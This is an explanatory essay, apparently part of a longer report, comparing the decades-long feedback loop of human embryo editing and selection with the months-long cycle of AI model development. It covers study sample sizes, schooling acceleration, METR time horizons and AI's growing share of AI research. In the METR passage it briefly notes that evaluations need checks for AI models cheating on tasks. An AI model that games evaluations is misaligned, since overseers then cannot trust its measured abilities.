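In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. Their father had HIV, and the edit was meant to disable CCR5, a gene that lets the virus enter cells. A third edited child, known as Amy, was born in 2019. Aurea, apparently the first child whose parents chose her embryo by polygenic score, was born in May 2020. All four are still at or near the start of primary school.

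| | Lulu and Nana | Amy | Aurea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
| Age in December 2026 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Turn 11 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
| Turn 25 | 2043 | 2044 | 2045 |
| Turn 60 | 2078 | 2079 | 2080 |

### What is known about the children

Almost all the public information about the edited children's health comes from He Jiankui. In 2018 he called the twins as healthy as any other babies, but Scientific American noted that he offered no evidence. It also reported that only one twin had both copies of CCR5 altered, so the other has at best partial protection. Chinese investigators promised that government health departments would monitor the children. A year after the twins' birth, AP found that nobody had revealed anything about the third child. *His baby gene editing shocked ethicists. Now he's in the lab again* (Michigan Public, 2023) reports that he declined to say whether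 the editing had done any harm. In 2025 he told the journalist John Connolly that the girls were "happy and healthy" and that the twins were at primary school.

Privacy is one reason for the silence. He Jiankui told the South China Morning Post that he did not want research to disturb the children too much, and that their happiness should come first. Other Chinese researchers proposed an institute to look after the three. *The gene edited CRISPR twins are growing up* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2022) discusses this proposal and the ethics of studying the children at all. They never agreed to be in an experiment, and they may reasonably refuse to be research subjects as adults. A programme that relied on evidence from its first children would have to allow for such refusals.

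More is public about how Aurea's parents chose her embryo than about how she has turned out. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The First Polygenic Risk Score Baby* reports that the clinic made 16 embryos with a donor's eggs and analysed six. Her father chose among four finalists, mainly to reduce the child's risk of heart disease. WHYY's *Startup offers genetic testing that promises to predict healthiest embryo* describes a lively, smiling toddler, but that doesn't show whether her arteries will be healthy at 60.

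Suppose screening like Aurea's cut the risk of heart disease by age 60 from 30 to 20 percent. Researchers would need about 290 screened people and 290 comparable unscreened ones for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If all of them were born the same year as Aurea, researchers would have the result in 2080.

Few studies are collecting data that could show what worked. Genomic Prediction, which scored Aurea's embryo, registered the *Embryo Health Study*, a "prospective longitudinal analysis" of 500 patients, but the study's stated purpose is to learn why patients want the information and how they see it. IRCCS San Raffaele's *Effects of Trophectoderm (TE) Biopsy on the Health and Development of Children* is scheduled to follow 330 children by questionnaire until October 2028. It could show whether removing cells from an embryo harms the child, but not whether polygenic scores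 predict anything.

### What a test at 8 or 11 could show

Some results don't require waiting for adulthood. Doctors could sequence the edited children's blood cells now, look for unintended changes and check whether HIV can still infect those cells. A blood sample would not rule out mosaicism, in which only some of the body's cells carry an edit. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The CRISPR children* warns that current technology may not allow a full understanding of the health risks.

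Intelligence can be measured much earlier in life than heart disease. The best evidence on how well childhood scores predict scores later in life comes from Scotland, where schools gave the same mental test in 1932 to 87,498 children, nearly everyone in the country born in 1921. The psychologist Ian Deary and colleagues later gave some of them the test again. Scores at 11 correlated 0.66 with scores at 79 and 0.54 with scores at 90. The people who survived and volunteered were more alike in ability than the original group, which lowers these correlations.

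A correlation of 0.66 is high for a gap of 68 years, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one child's later score. A child who scored 115 at age 11 would be expected to score about 110 at 79, give or take 11 points. Most of that uncertainty cancels out in the average of a few hundred children.

Genes also account for more of the differences in intelligence as children grow up. Claire Haworth and colleagues (2010) pooled data on 11,000 pairs of twins from four countries and estimated a heritability of 41 percent at age 9, 55 percent at 12 and 66 percent at 17. One likely reason is that older children choose more of their own activities and friends, which can amplify the effects of small genetic differences. A test at age 8 might therefore understate the eventual effect of selection.

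The size of this problem can be estimated for a group whose adult gain would be 5.5 points, about what choosing the best of five embryos might yield today. A straight line through Haworth's first two figures gives a heritability of about 36 percent at 8 and 50 percent at 11. If the gain grows in proportion to the genetic standard deviation, and the comparison group is otherwise identical, then an 80 percent chance of detecting it requires these numbers:

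| Age at testing | Expected difference | Children needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1 points | about 210 |
| 11 | 4.8 points | about 150 |
| Adult | 5.5 points | about 120 |

So a study could make up for testing at 8 by recruiting 90 more children per group, which is far easier than waiting another 17 years. Children born in 2027 would reach the test at 8 in 2035 and the test at 25 in 2052. The loss at younger ages may also be smaller than assumed in the table, because Herasight's score worked almost as well in American children aged 9 and 10 as in British adults.

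A fair comparison group would be harder to find. Parents who pay for embryo scoring are probably richer and better educated than average, so their children might do well on tests anyway. Researchers could avoid this problem by checking whether differences in embryo scores between a couple's children predict differences in the children's test results.

Even a good result at age 11 would leave some harms undetected. Schizophrenia usually appears in the late teens or twenties, and infertility may not be discovered until people try to have children. A school-age test also doesn't show whether somebody will do original research, which self-reinforcing improvement requires.

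### Whether living people already supply the data

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen of the Berkeley Genomics Project argues in the *FAQ* that reprogenetics probably doesn't need end-to-end testing, from embryo to adult, because the billions of living people who carry different combinations of variants already provide a natural experiment. The remaining work is mostly stem-cell biology, which researchers can test quickly and largely in animals. Animal tests could reveal safety problems but would help little in testing gains in intelligence, because no measure of animal intelligence carries over well to people.

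The argument is strongest for a single round of embryo selection. Each child gets a random half of each parent's genes, so differences between siblings resemble the results of a randomized trial. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* recommends testing scores within families because parents choosing an embryo are choosing among potential siblings. Choosing the best of five embryos raises the score by about 0.8 population standard deviations, and two ordinary siblings often differ by that much. Sibling data can therefore show the effects of a higher score fairly well, but a trial would still be useful for finding harms from the procedure.

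Mistakes in such data are also quick to correct. In June 2019, Xinzhu Wei and Rasmus Nielsen reported from UK Biobank data that people with two naturally disabled copies of CCR5 tended to die earlier, which suggested that the edited twins might too. Scientists then found a systematic error in the dataset, and the result disappeared once Wei and Nielsen allowed for it (Greshko, 2019, *Error undermines finding of health risks in first gene-edited babies*). The journal retracted the paper four months after publishing it. Even if the original finding had been correct, it might not have applied to the twins, because their edits differ from the natural variant.

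A critic in the discussion below the *FAQ* objects that geneticists have evidence only of small, local effects. The critic calls it a "grave error" to assume that the effects still add up without side effects when someone combines them all, and says that measuring the side effects would take decades. Benson-Tilsen replies mostly about eugenics, which the critic had also raised. But he tells another commenter that researchers have used siblings to validate scores with hundreds of variants, and that a 2026 *Nature* study shows no visible departure from a straight line up to about two standard deviations on the trait.

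That evidence covers a narrower range of scores than it seems to. If the correlation between score and ability is 0.45, as Herasight estimates, then people two standard deviations above average in ability have scores only 0.9 standard deviations above average, which is about the shift from one round of selection. Five rounds of choosing the best of ten could raise the score by up to 5.5 standard deviations, which about 1 person in 40 million would reach naturally. A database of half a million people would contain about 16 people above four standard deviations and probably none above five. Sibling tests have the same limit, since only about a dozen of Herasight's 4,642 pairs would differ by three standard deviations or more.

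Benson-Tilsen's more distant goal is to let parents give a child an expected IQ of about 175. He points out that people with one-in-a-million minds already exist, but common variants alone don't explain their intelligence. At a correlation of 0.45, raising a polygenic score by one standard deviation adds about 6.8 IQ points, so reaching 175 with today's score would take an increase of about 11 standard deviations, which would produce a genome unlike that of anyone alive. A more accurate score would require a smaller shift, though probably still one beyond the range of good data. He lists the effect of pushing a score very far among the open problems, and expects safety to limit how far anyone should go.

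Another commenter worries, based only on personal impressions, that some variants might raise intelligence by making people less content and so more likely to look for problems to solve. In reply to someone else with a similar worry, Benson-Tilsen guesses that any hidden side effects would be small, because intelligence goes along with mostly good or neutral outcomes. That is reassuring for one round of selection, but twelve rounds would multiply even a small side effect. A full trial would therefore add little to what comparing siblings can show about one round, but it would add a great deal for a genome far outside the natural range.

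### Why a score wears out when nobody grows up

In iterated embryo selection, the laboratory applies the same score each round to embryos that are less and less like the people the score was derived from. As in cattle, the reshuffling of chromosomes gradually separates the variants in the score from the variants that cause the effects, but in humans this should be slow. Two sites a million DNA letters apart have about a 1 percent chance of separating in each generation, or 11 percent over twelve rounds, and many scores use variants much closer than that to the causal ones.

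Selection itself probably does more damage. After a few rounds, most embryos carry the variants to which the score gives the largest weights. They then differ mainly in variants that the score measures badly or misses, so the score becomes worse at ranking them even if every weight is right. Some weights will also be wrong, and if a useless or harmful variant has a positive weight, the laboratory will favour it in every round until all the embryos carry it. With ordinary children, people would eventually notice that the predicted gains had not appeared.

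Cattle breeders retrain their scores with records from each new generation. To do the same, a human programme would have to pause, let some embryos become children, and measure them. The pause would last 10 years if they were tested at age 8, 13 years at age 11 and 27 years at age 25, including two years for pregnancy, testing and analysis. One such pause would lengthen a programme of twelve one-year rounds followed by 25 years of growing up from 37 years to 47, 50 or 64.

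Whether the pause is worth it depends on how fast accuracy falls. The table compares spending 13 extra years on retraining with spending them on 13 more untested rounds. It gives total gain as a multiple of the first round's gain, holds everything except accuracy constant, and optimistically assumes that retraining fully restores accuracy.

| Accuracy lost per round | 12 rounds | 12 rounds, retraining after the sixth | 25 rounds, no retraining |
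|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 9.4 | 9.3 |
| 20% | 4.7 | 7.4 | 5.0 |

At a 10 percent loss, retraining and continuing with untested rounds produce about the same gain. At 20 percent, retraining is far better, because the untested rounds could never add up to more than five times the first round's gain, however many there were. Nobody knows the real rate of loss in humans. The untested rounds would also add new mutations and epigenetic errors, which the table doesn't include.

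Retraining the score would take a lot of children as well as a lot of time. A laboratory could learn that it should stop from about 530 children, enough to notice that the score's correlation with ability had fallen from 0.36 to 0.25. Finding out which variants had the wrong weights would take far more. Researchers would need about 88,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect of one common variant worth 0.2 IQ points, even with a lenient statistical threshold.

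The laboratory could avoid the pause by continuing its work while a few hundred children are born from the early rounds. With one-year rounds, results from the first round's children at age 8 could guide the eleventh or twelfth round. This would add no years, but the evidence would always be about ten rounds out of date, and the most extreme genomes would still be untested when the last embryos were ready.

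### Calls for a ten-year wait

Opponents of heritable editing want to postpone even the first of these measurements. Smith and Hunt's *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (August 2026) argues against any use for at least ten years, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety, and unresolved questions of ethics and governance. Three professional and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy had called for a ten-year moratorium in May 2025, and ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated the call that November. The biologist Paul Knoepfler, in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026), also wants a temporary moratorium, although he describes recent laboratory work on editing embryos as exciting.

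If everyone followed Smith and Hunt's advice, the next edited children would be born in about 2037 at the earliest. They would be 8 in 2045 and 25 in 2062. The wait could be longer, because Smith and Hunt want the moratorium to last until society reaches a consensus, and nobody can predict when that will happen. The geneticist Eric Lander had earlier proposed a five-year moratorium along with a similar test of broad consensus in each country.

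According to BioEdge (2025), the legal scholar Kerry Macintosh argues that combining a moratorium with a consensus requirement "threatens medical progress" and that governments should permit closely regulated use instead. Cathy Tie, whose New York company Origin Genomics is testing ways to repair disease genes, wants to proceed now. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, reports that the company aims to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. But Tie would restrict editing to severe, well-understood diseases, and she says in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* that the technology is not ready for enhancement.

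The disagreement about medical need is partly about how many people embryo editing would help. Most couples at risk of passing on a single-gene disease can already use IVF to choose an unaffected embryo, so editing would be essential only for the few who cannot produce one. Editing against common diseases could help many more people. *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven*, a 2025 comment in *Nature*, accepts that mathematical models show editing could reduce the risk of these diseases, but calls the benefits uncertain and the risks considerable.

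A ten-year moratorium would delay enhancement by the full ten years only if editing were otherwise ready today. Laboratories could use the wait to run five-year macaque tests like those that IVG would need. If making editing safe enough for a first trial took eight years, the moratorium would add only two. It would not shorten the later follow-up, because researchers cannot observe how edited children turn out until after they are born. These proposals do not cover embryo selection, so researchers could meanwhile measure the screened children who are already growing up.

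## Accelerated schooling: how many years education could give back

A child born from a selected or edited embryo still has to spend about two decades in education. The timing example assumed that people become skilled adults at 25. Most scientists qualify later, but a few very able people have earned doctorates in their early twenties. Schools could let more children move that fast, though the evidence on how this affects them comes mainly from one American project and a small Australian one.

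### How old new scientists are

People who earned a doctorate in science or engineering in the United States in 2024 had a median age of 30.7, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Median age and age distribution of research doctorate recipients*. In mathematics and the physical sciences, it was 29.3. Across all fields, only 0.7 percent of recipients, about 380 people, were 25 or younger.

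The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Science and engineering research doctorate recipients* shows that the typical recipient finished eight years after a bachelor's degree but spent only 5.6 years in the doctoral programme. The other 2.4 years or so were spent on jobs, separate master's degrees and gaps between courses. Eliminating that time would lower the median age at completion to about 28 without anyone learning faster.

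Long training also tends to postpone parenthood. Only 15.6 percent of the new science and engineering doctorate recipients had a dependent child, although most were older than 27, the average age at which people have children. A shorter education could therefore reduce the generation interval as well as the maturation time, if graduates chose to start families sooner.

Scientists become independent even later. CUPA-HR's *The Aging of Tenure-Track Faculty in Higher Ed* reports that most new assistant professors, the most junior permanent-track faculty in American universities, are in their thirties. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main American funder of medical research. Its *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026) gives a median age of about 42 for scientists winning their first major grant for a project of their own, or 41 for those with a PhD.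 The typical biologist earns a doctorate at 30.4, so the grant comes about a decade after the degree.

Biologists do skilled research during that decade, often in somebody else's laboratory, so not all of it counts as maturation time. But the decade still matters if a new method of enhancement depends on young researchers pursuing their own ideas. Clancy's *Age and the impact of innovations* reports that young scientists' share of the NIH's standard research grants fell from 18 percent in 1983 to about 3 percent in 2010. Funders can change this. In 2025 the median age for a first major grant was 34 among recipients of one NIH award for early-career researchers, though only 12 people got their first major grant that way.

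### Skipping a grade and later scientific work

The best evidence on faster schooling comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed several thousand very able Americans since the 1970s. Its founders identified them by giving children of 12 or 13 the SAT, a university entrance test that most people take at about 17. *When Less Is More* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2012) used the project's first three groups, 3,467 people in all. The first group scored in the top 1 percent for their age, the second in the top 0.5 percent and the third in the top 0.01 percent.

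Park and colleagues compared 363 people who had skipped at least one school grade after taking the test with 657 similar people who had not. Most skippers skipped only one grade. The outcomes below cover science, technology, engineering and mathematics, but "any doctorate" also includes medical and law degrees.

| Outcome | Grade skippers | Matched non-skippers |
|---|---|---|
| Any doctorate | 32.0% | 20.1% |
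| Science PhD | 16.3% | 7.9% |
| Published a scientific paper | 20.9% | 13.4% |
| Held a patent | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Median age at science PhD | 26.2 | 27.8 |
| Median age at first paper | 25.6 | 27.1 |

Children who saved about a year at school were still ahead a decade later and had not lost that time to longer degrees or time off. They were also about twice as likely to earn a science PhD, which may matter more for research than finishing 1.6 years sooner.

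The advantage varied by sex and by group. Among men, 22.4 percent of skippers earned science PhDs, compared with 11.5 percent of non-skippers. Among women, the figures were 3.4 and 3.9 percent, partly because women in the project more often chose medicine or law. The first group's skippers also had more citations by age 50, but Park and colleagues found no significant difference in the third group at 42. Small early advantages may take decades to add up, or skipping may have mattered less for the younger groups.

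The second explanation fits the ages at first publication. Skippers first published 2.8 years earlier than non-skippers in the first group, 1.7 years earlier in the second and 0.3 years earlier in the third. The skippers' median age stayed between 25.2 and 25.8, while the non-skippers' fell from 28.0 to 26.1, perhaps because non-skippers in the third group had about three other kinds of acceleration each, such as university courses taken at school.

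An age of 25 therefore looks closer to what very able people now achieve with a good deal of help than to a cautious assumption. Even grade skippers from the top 0.01 percent earned their science PhDs at a median age of 26.3. Skipping one more grade might lower that median a little, but people who have already used the easy ways of saving time have less left to save.

Few children enhanced with current methods would be this able. If embryo selection raised average IQ by 5.5 points, the share of children above today's top 1 percent threshold would rise from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 40. Most of the others would need some other way to finish early. The average child would reach that threshold only with a gain of about 35 points.

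### What matching can and can't rule out

A child who skips a grade is likely to be more able and more ambitious than a classmate who doesn't, and might have done better even without skipping. To account for this, Park and colleagues compared each skipper with close counterparts. They matched people exactly on sex and on grades skipped before the test. They also matched them on their estimated chance of skipping, called a propensity score, which was based on test scores, favourite subjects, parents' education and jobs, and other facts.

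Matching worked well for everything the project had measured, but it can't balance what nobody recorded, such as a child's persistence or how hard the parents pushed. Park and colleagues calculated that a hidden influence could explain their significant results if it raised the odds of skipping a grade by 11 to 34 percent, depending on the outcome, and also strongly affected later success.

That isn't much, because ambition could plausibly raise the odds of skipping by a third, and ambitious children are also more likely to earn PhDs. The evidence that skipping makes people scientists is therefore only moderate. There is stronger evidence that it saves time, since a child who skips a year of school will finish a year earlier unless something else fills the gap. But the comparison of PhD ages includes only about 59 skippers and 52 non-skippers, and the skippers who earned PhDs may have differed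 from the non-skippers who did.

Studies of income have the same weakness. Utah Valley University reports that its researcher Russell Warne found that people who had skipped grades had higher incomes, except between their mid-twenties and mid-thirties, when the difference was close to zero. Warne warns that motivation, rather than skipping grades, may explain the pattern.

### Wellbeing at 50

Teachers and parents often worry that acceleration will make a child lonely or unhappy. For *Academic Acceleration in Gifted Youth and Fruitless Concerns Regarding Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow surveyed 1,636 people from the same three groups at about age 50. They gave each person one point for each advanced or university course taken at school and four for each grade skipped, then compared this acceleration score with questionnaires on life satisfaction, positive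 and negative feelings, self-worth and sense of purpose.

The correlation between acceleration and overall wellbeing was −0.06, too small to matter in practice. A second sample of 478 people, who had been students at leading American science graduate schools in 1992, showed a positive correlation of 0.11. Both samples scored above national averages on most of the wellbeing measures.

These results are reassuring about skipping a grade or taking university courses early, but they are much weaker evidence about starting university at 13. The three groups finished high school at average ages of 17.8, 17.7 and 17.2. In the graduate-school sample, only two of the 410 people with usable data had finished before 16. Parents had also entered everyone in the three main groups for a talent search. Bernstein and colleagues had no measure of wellbeing from before the acceleration, so they could have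 missed a small harm if schools accelerated mostly children who were already happy.

Noreen, Lubinski and Benbow (2025) asked people from the project about their schooling and found that they wanted advanced and challenging material. Their views did not depend on how successful their careers had become by 50. Noreen and colleagues argue that no more research is needed to confirm that acceleration is good practice for gifted students. That may be right for the modest acceleration schools usually offer. But Lubinski and Benbow worked on all three of these studies, so the studies do not independently support one another. None of them tested the far greater acceleration needed to change the length of a generation of researchers.

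### Children who finished school three or more years early

*Exceptionally Gifted Children* (Gross, 2006) is the main evidence on accelerated schooling. It followed 60 young Australians for two decades, all with IQs of at least 160. Fewer than 1 person in 10,000 scores that high. Seventeen of the 60 finished school at least three years early, which Gross calls radical acceleration. Five gained two years, five gained one, and 33 stayed with children of their own age.

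Most of the 17 started university between the ages of 11 and 15, and almost all earned PhDs. None regretted the acceleration, and several wished they had moved faster. Of the 33 who were never accelerated, two dropped out of high school, several left university, and six had counselling. The five who skipped a single grade were not much happier with school, because the new work soon became as easy as the old.

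A girl whom Gross calls Sally Huang finished school at 13 and earned her first degree at 16 and a PhD in theoretical physics at 21, with five papers in major journals. That put her nearly ten years ahead of the typical American scientist. A boy called Chris Otway earned his PhD in pure mathematics at 24.

Gross had no control group and did not use matching, so the study can't show that acceleration caused the differences between the groups. Schools more readily accelerated children who were good at mathematics, played sport and got on well with others. They were more reluctant to accelerate a boy whose passion was maps and another who read psychology textbooks. Those preferences could account for some of the gap in friendships and happiness. The study does show that some people can complete a research degree at 21 and look back on the experience with pleasure, but not what share of equally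 able children could do the same.

### More to learn before the first discovery

Some students move through school faster, but the amount they have to learn has been growing. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. Each generation of scientists has to learn what earlier generations discovered before it can add anything, so "it takes people longer to get to the knowledge frontier", as Jones told the Kellogg School (2011). In a 2009 paper, he argued that people respond by studying for longer, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams.

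Jones (2010), in *Age and Great Invention*, tested part of this idea using data on Nobel Prize winners and inventors of major technologies. The average age at which they did their greatest work rose by about six years over the twentieth century. NBER's *Great Inventions Come Later in Life* reports that the rise was about eight years after allowing for changes in field and nationality, and that the age at first patent shows a similar trend. The delay came mostly at the start of careers and closely tracked the age at which scientists earned their PhDs. People did not make up for the later start by being more productive after early middle age.

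A rise of six to eight years per century would cancel the 1.6 years saved by grade skipping in about 20 to 27 years, which is less than one 35-year loop of self-reinforcing improvement. The second generation of enhanced researchers would need to skip another grade to start work at the same age as the first.

The burden may not have to keep growing at this rate. Jones and Bruce Weinberg showed in 2011 that the trend can reverse within a field. In physics, the share of Nobel-winning work done by the age of 40 peaked at 78 percent in 1934, just after quantum mechanics had made much of the older physics less useful to know. By 2000 it had fallen to about 19 percent. A new theory or tool can let young people reach the frontier quickly, but nobody can plan when one will arrive.

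Training may also have lengthened for reasons other than the growth of knowledge. Young scientists' share of NIH grants fell over 27 years, a period in which the long-run trend would have raised the age of discovery by only about two years. Competition for jobs and funding probably explains much of the rest of the fall. NIH also reports that the age at first major grant rose through the 1990s and 2000s but has stayed level since 2021, even though medical knowledge has kept growing.

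An average also does not set a minimum age. Jones, Reedy and Weinberg (2014), in *Age and scientific genius*, conclude that great work typically peaks in middle age but that some scientists do theirs much earlier or later. Enhanced people might also learn faster, which would offset some of the burden. Specialising could help too, since a team of 20-year-olds who each know one subject deeply could do work that none of them could do alone. But they would be less likely to notice a connection between two subjects if none of them had studied both.

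### What AI tutors have been shown to save

AI tutors could let children learn at their own pace without an expensive private teacher. In a 2025 trial by Gregory Kestin and colleagues, 194 Harvard physics students each studied one topic with an AI tutor and another in a well-taught class. The typical student learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and spent a median of 49 minutes on it, compared with 60 minutes in class.

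Those 11 minutes are the most relevant result here because they measure time saved, not just test scores. If students saved the same 18 percent of all 16 years from first grade to a bachelor's degree, they would graduate almost three years earlier. The trial gives little reason to expect that, because it covered two lessons, tested students straight afterwards, and used a tutor that the teachers had carefully prepared for those lessons.

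Badly designed AI tools can slow learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested AI tools with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without help. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm, but its users did no better on the exam than students who had practised without AI.

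Some of the larger claims depend on how people convert test scores into years of schooling. In 2025 World Bank researchers reported that a six-week after-school programme with an AI tutor in Nigeria had raised scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, which they compared to one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. The gain is impressive, but the comparison reflects how little students there usually learn in a year, and the students did not complete two years of the curriculum in six weeks. Alpha School, an American private school chain, advertises that its pupils learn twice as fast with two hours of academic work a day. Its families choose the school and most pay high fees, so comparing its pupils with national averages has the same selection problem as studies of grade skipping, without the matching those studies use to reduce it.

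None of these trials followed students long enough to see whether they left school earlier. Schools would also have to let students move on early, since a child who finishes the year's mathematics by February saves no time if the next course starts in September.

### Schooling that ends at 18, 22 or 30

The table below recalculates the earlier self-reinforcing loop, in which research takes ten years, for different ages at the end of education. Thirty is close to the current median age for finishing a science doctorate in the United States, and 22 is close to the age at which Sally Huang finished. Eighteen is younger than anyone described above was on earning a PhD. The last column again assumes that each loop doubles the power of the method.

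| Education ends at | Length of one loop | Third improved method arrives in | The same, if research takes 5 years | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 28 years | year 84 | year 69 | 2.5% |
| 22 | 32 years | year 96 | year 81 | 2.2% |
| 25 | 35 years | year 105 | year 90 | 2.0% |
| 30 | 40 years | year 120 | year 105 | 1.7% |

Ending education at 22 instead of 30 shortens the loop by a fifth. That would take much larger changes than an ordinary grade skip, which would shorten a 35-year loop by less than 5 percent, based on the evidence from Park and colleagues. Cutting the research stage from ten years to five shortens the loop as much as ending education five years earlier, and it may be easier if the researchers have good equipment and help from AI.

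The table assumes that people can pursue their own ideas as soon as they qualify. If they had to wait until 41 for a major grant, as American scientists with PhDs typically do, a loop would last 51 years. Ending education eight years earlier, with the later stages taking just as long, would reduce that to 43. Funding people as soon as they earned a doctorate at 30 would reduce it to 40 without any change to schools.

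Earlier graduation also adds working years. Someone who starts research at 22 and retires at 65 works for 43 years, 23 percent more than the 35 years of someone who starts at 30. Jones found that scientists do not recover the output they lose to a late start, so the extra years could be worth having even if they did little to speed up the loop.

### Experience, maturity and choice

Some parts of becoming a researcher take time even for people who learn very fast. A gifted student may master a biology textbook in a week, but ten four-month experiments on human egg precursors, each depending on the result of the last, would still take more than three years. Mathematics has no equivalent wait, which may be one reason the youngest people to earn doctorates tend to earn them in mathematics and physics. Reproductive biology, the field enhancement most depends on, is among the slower fields to learn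 by doing.

The brain's wiring also keeps developing into the early thirties. The youngest PhDs did original research well before then, but that doesn't show that a 20-year-old would be ready to run a clinical trial in which mistakes could harm children for life.

Children may not want to go through school as fast as they can. Chris Otway could have started university at 13 but thought that would be too young. He spent four years on the last two years of school, took ten subjects instead of five, and started university at 16. This delayed university by nearly three years, but he enjoyed a much broader education and still earned a PhD at 24.

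He then joined a consultancy that advises companies on financial strategy. Sally Huang followed her physics PhD with a business degree and a job in management. A society that enhanced its children in the hope of getting more scientists would have to accept such choices. In Park and colleagues' study, only about one in six grade skippers earned a science PhD, and few of those would have gone into genetics or reproductive biology.

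## AI development in 2025 and 2026: the cycle it is compared with

AI companies also use each version of their product to help build the next, but their versions are months apart rather than decades. The leading developers include Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Google, which makes Gemini.

### How a developer makes a model

The cycle starts with research, in which engineers and their AI models test changes on a small scale and keep the ones that help. Training follows in two stages, which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that worked. This stage teaches the model to solve science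 problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant.

The developer then tests the model's abilities and safety and releases it. Its researchers use the new model to build the next one, often before the public has access to it. The stages can also overlap. A developer can repeat reinforcement learning on a model it has already pretrained, so releases can come closer together than full training runs.

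Testing an AI model is quick compared with waiting for a child to grow up. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its main test involves about 1,000 runs. These should take a day, but repairs and checks for cheating extend this to at least one or two weeks. A comparable check on screened children could not begin until they were about eight.

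### How often new models appear

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, as the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by early September 2026 and followed it with GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. According to the testing company Artificial Analysis, Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users on 28 October and released Gemini 4 Neon three weeks later, its fourth model in seven weeks.

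Counting releases exaggerates the pace, because some new models are only slightly better than the last and others are mainly cheaper. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. A better unit would be the time ability takes to grow by a fixed amount.

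### Measuring ability in human working time

METR measures AI models by their time horizon, which is the length of task a model has a 50 percent chance of completing, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long their successful attempts take. AI models then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time, and the horizon is the time at which that chance is 50 percent. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

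*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 13 models and 170 tasks. The shortest tasks took people a second or so and the longest about 30 hours. One 56-minute task was to write a program that converts data from one format to another. The best model at the time had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

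Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the doubling time was about 3.6 months, and public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The five doublings from 50 minutes to 27 hours took about 20 months, or four months each, which roughly agrees with METR's figure even though the tasks had changed.

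A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase every year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had already measured that pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

### How far to trust the doubling time

The trend is more certain than any single time horizon. Cotra reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test contained few long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human task times. Every horizon could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the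 harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested.

The same proportional increase in AI's time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

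The tasks also have clearer instructions than most work, and a computer can score them, which suits reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Some of METR's newer tests require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

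Lower ability on messy work would matter little for this comparison if that ability were growing just as fast. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that it was. Naam (2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that it no longer is. At 80 percent reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for real research work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on the chart implied. The extrapolated horizons come from converting Epoch AI's index scores, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but the objection is serious. For real research work, 3.6 months may be too short.

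### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks the share of the company's research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

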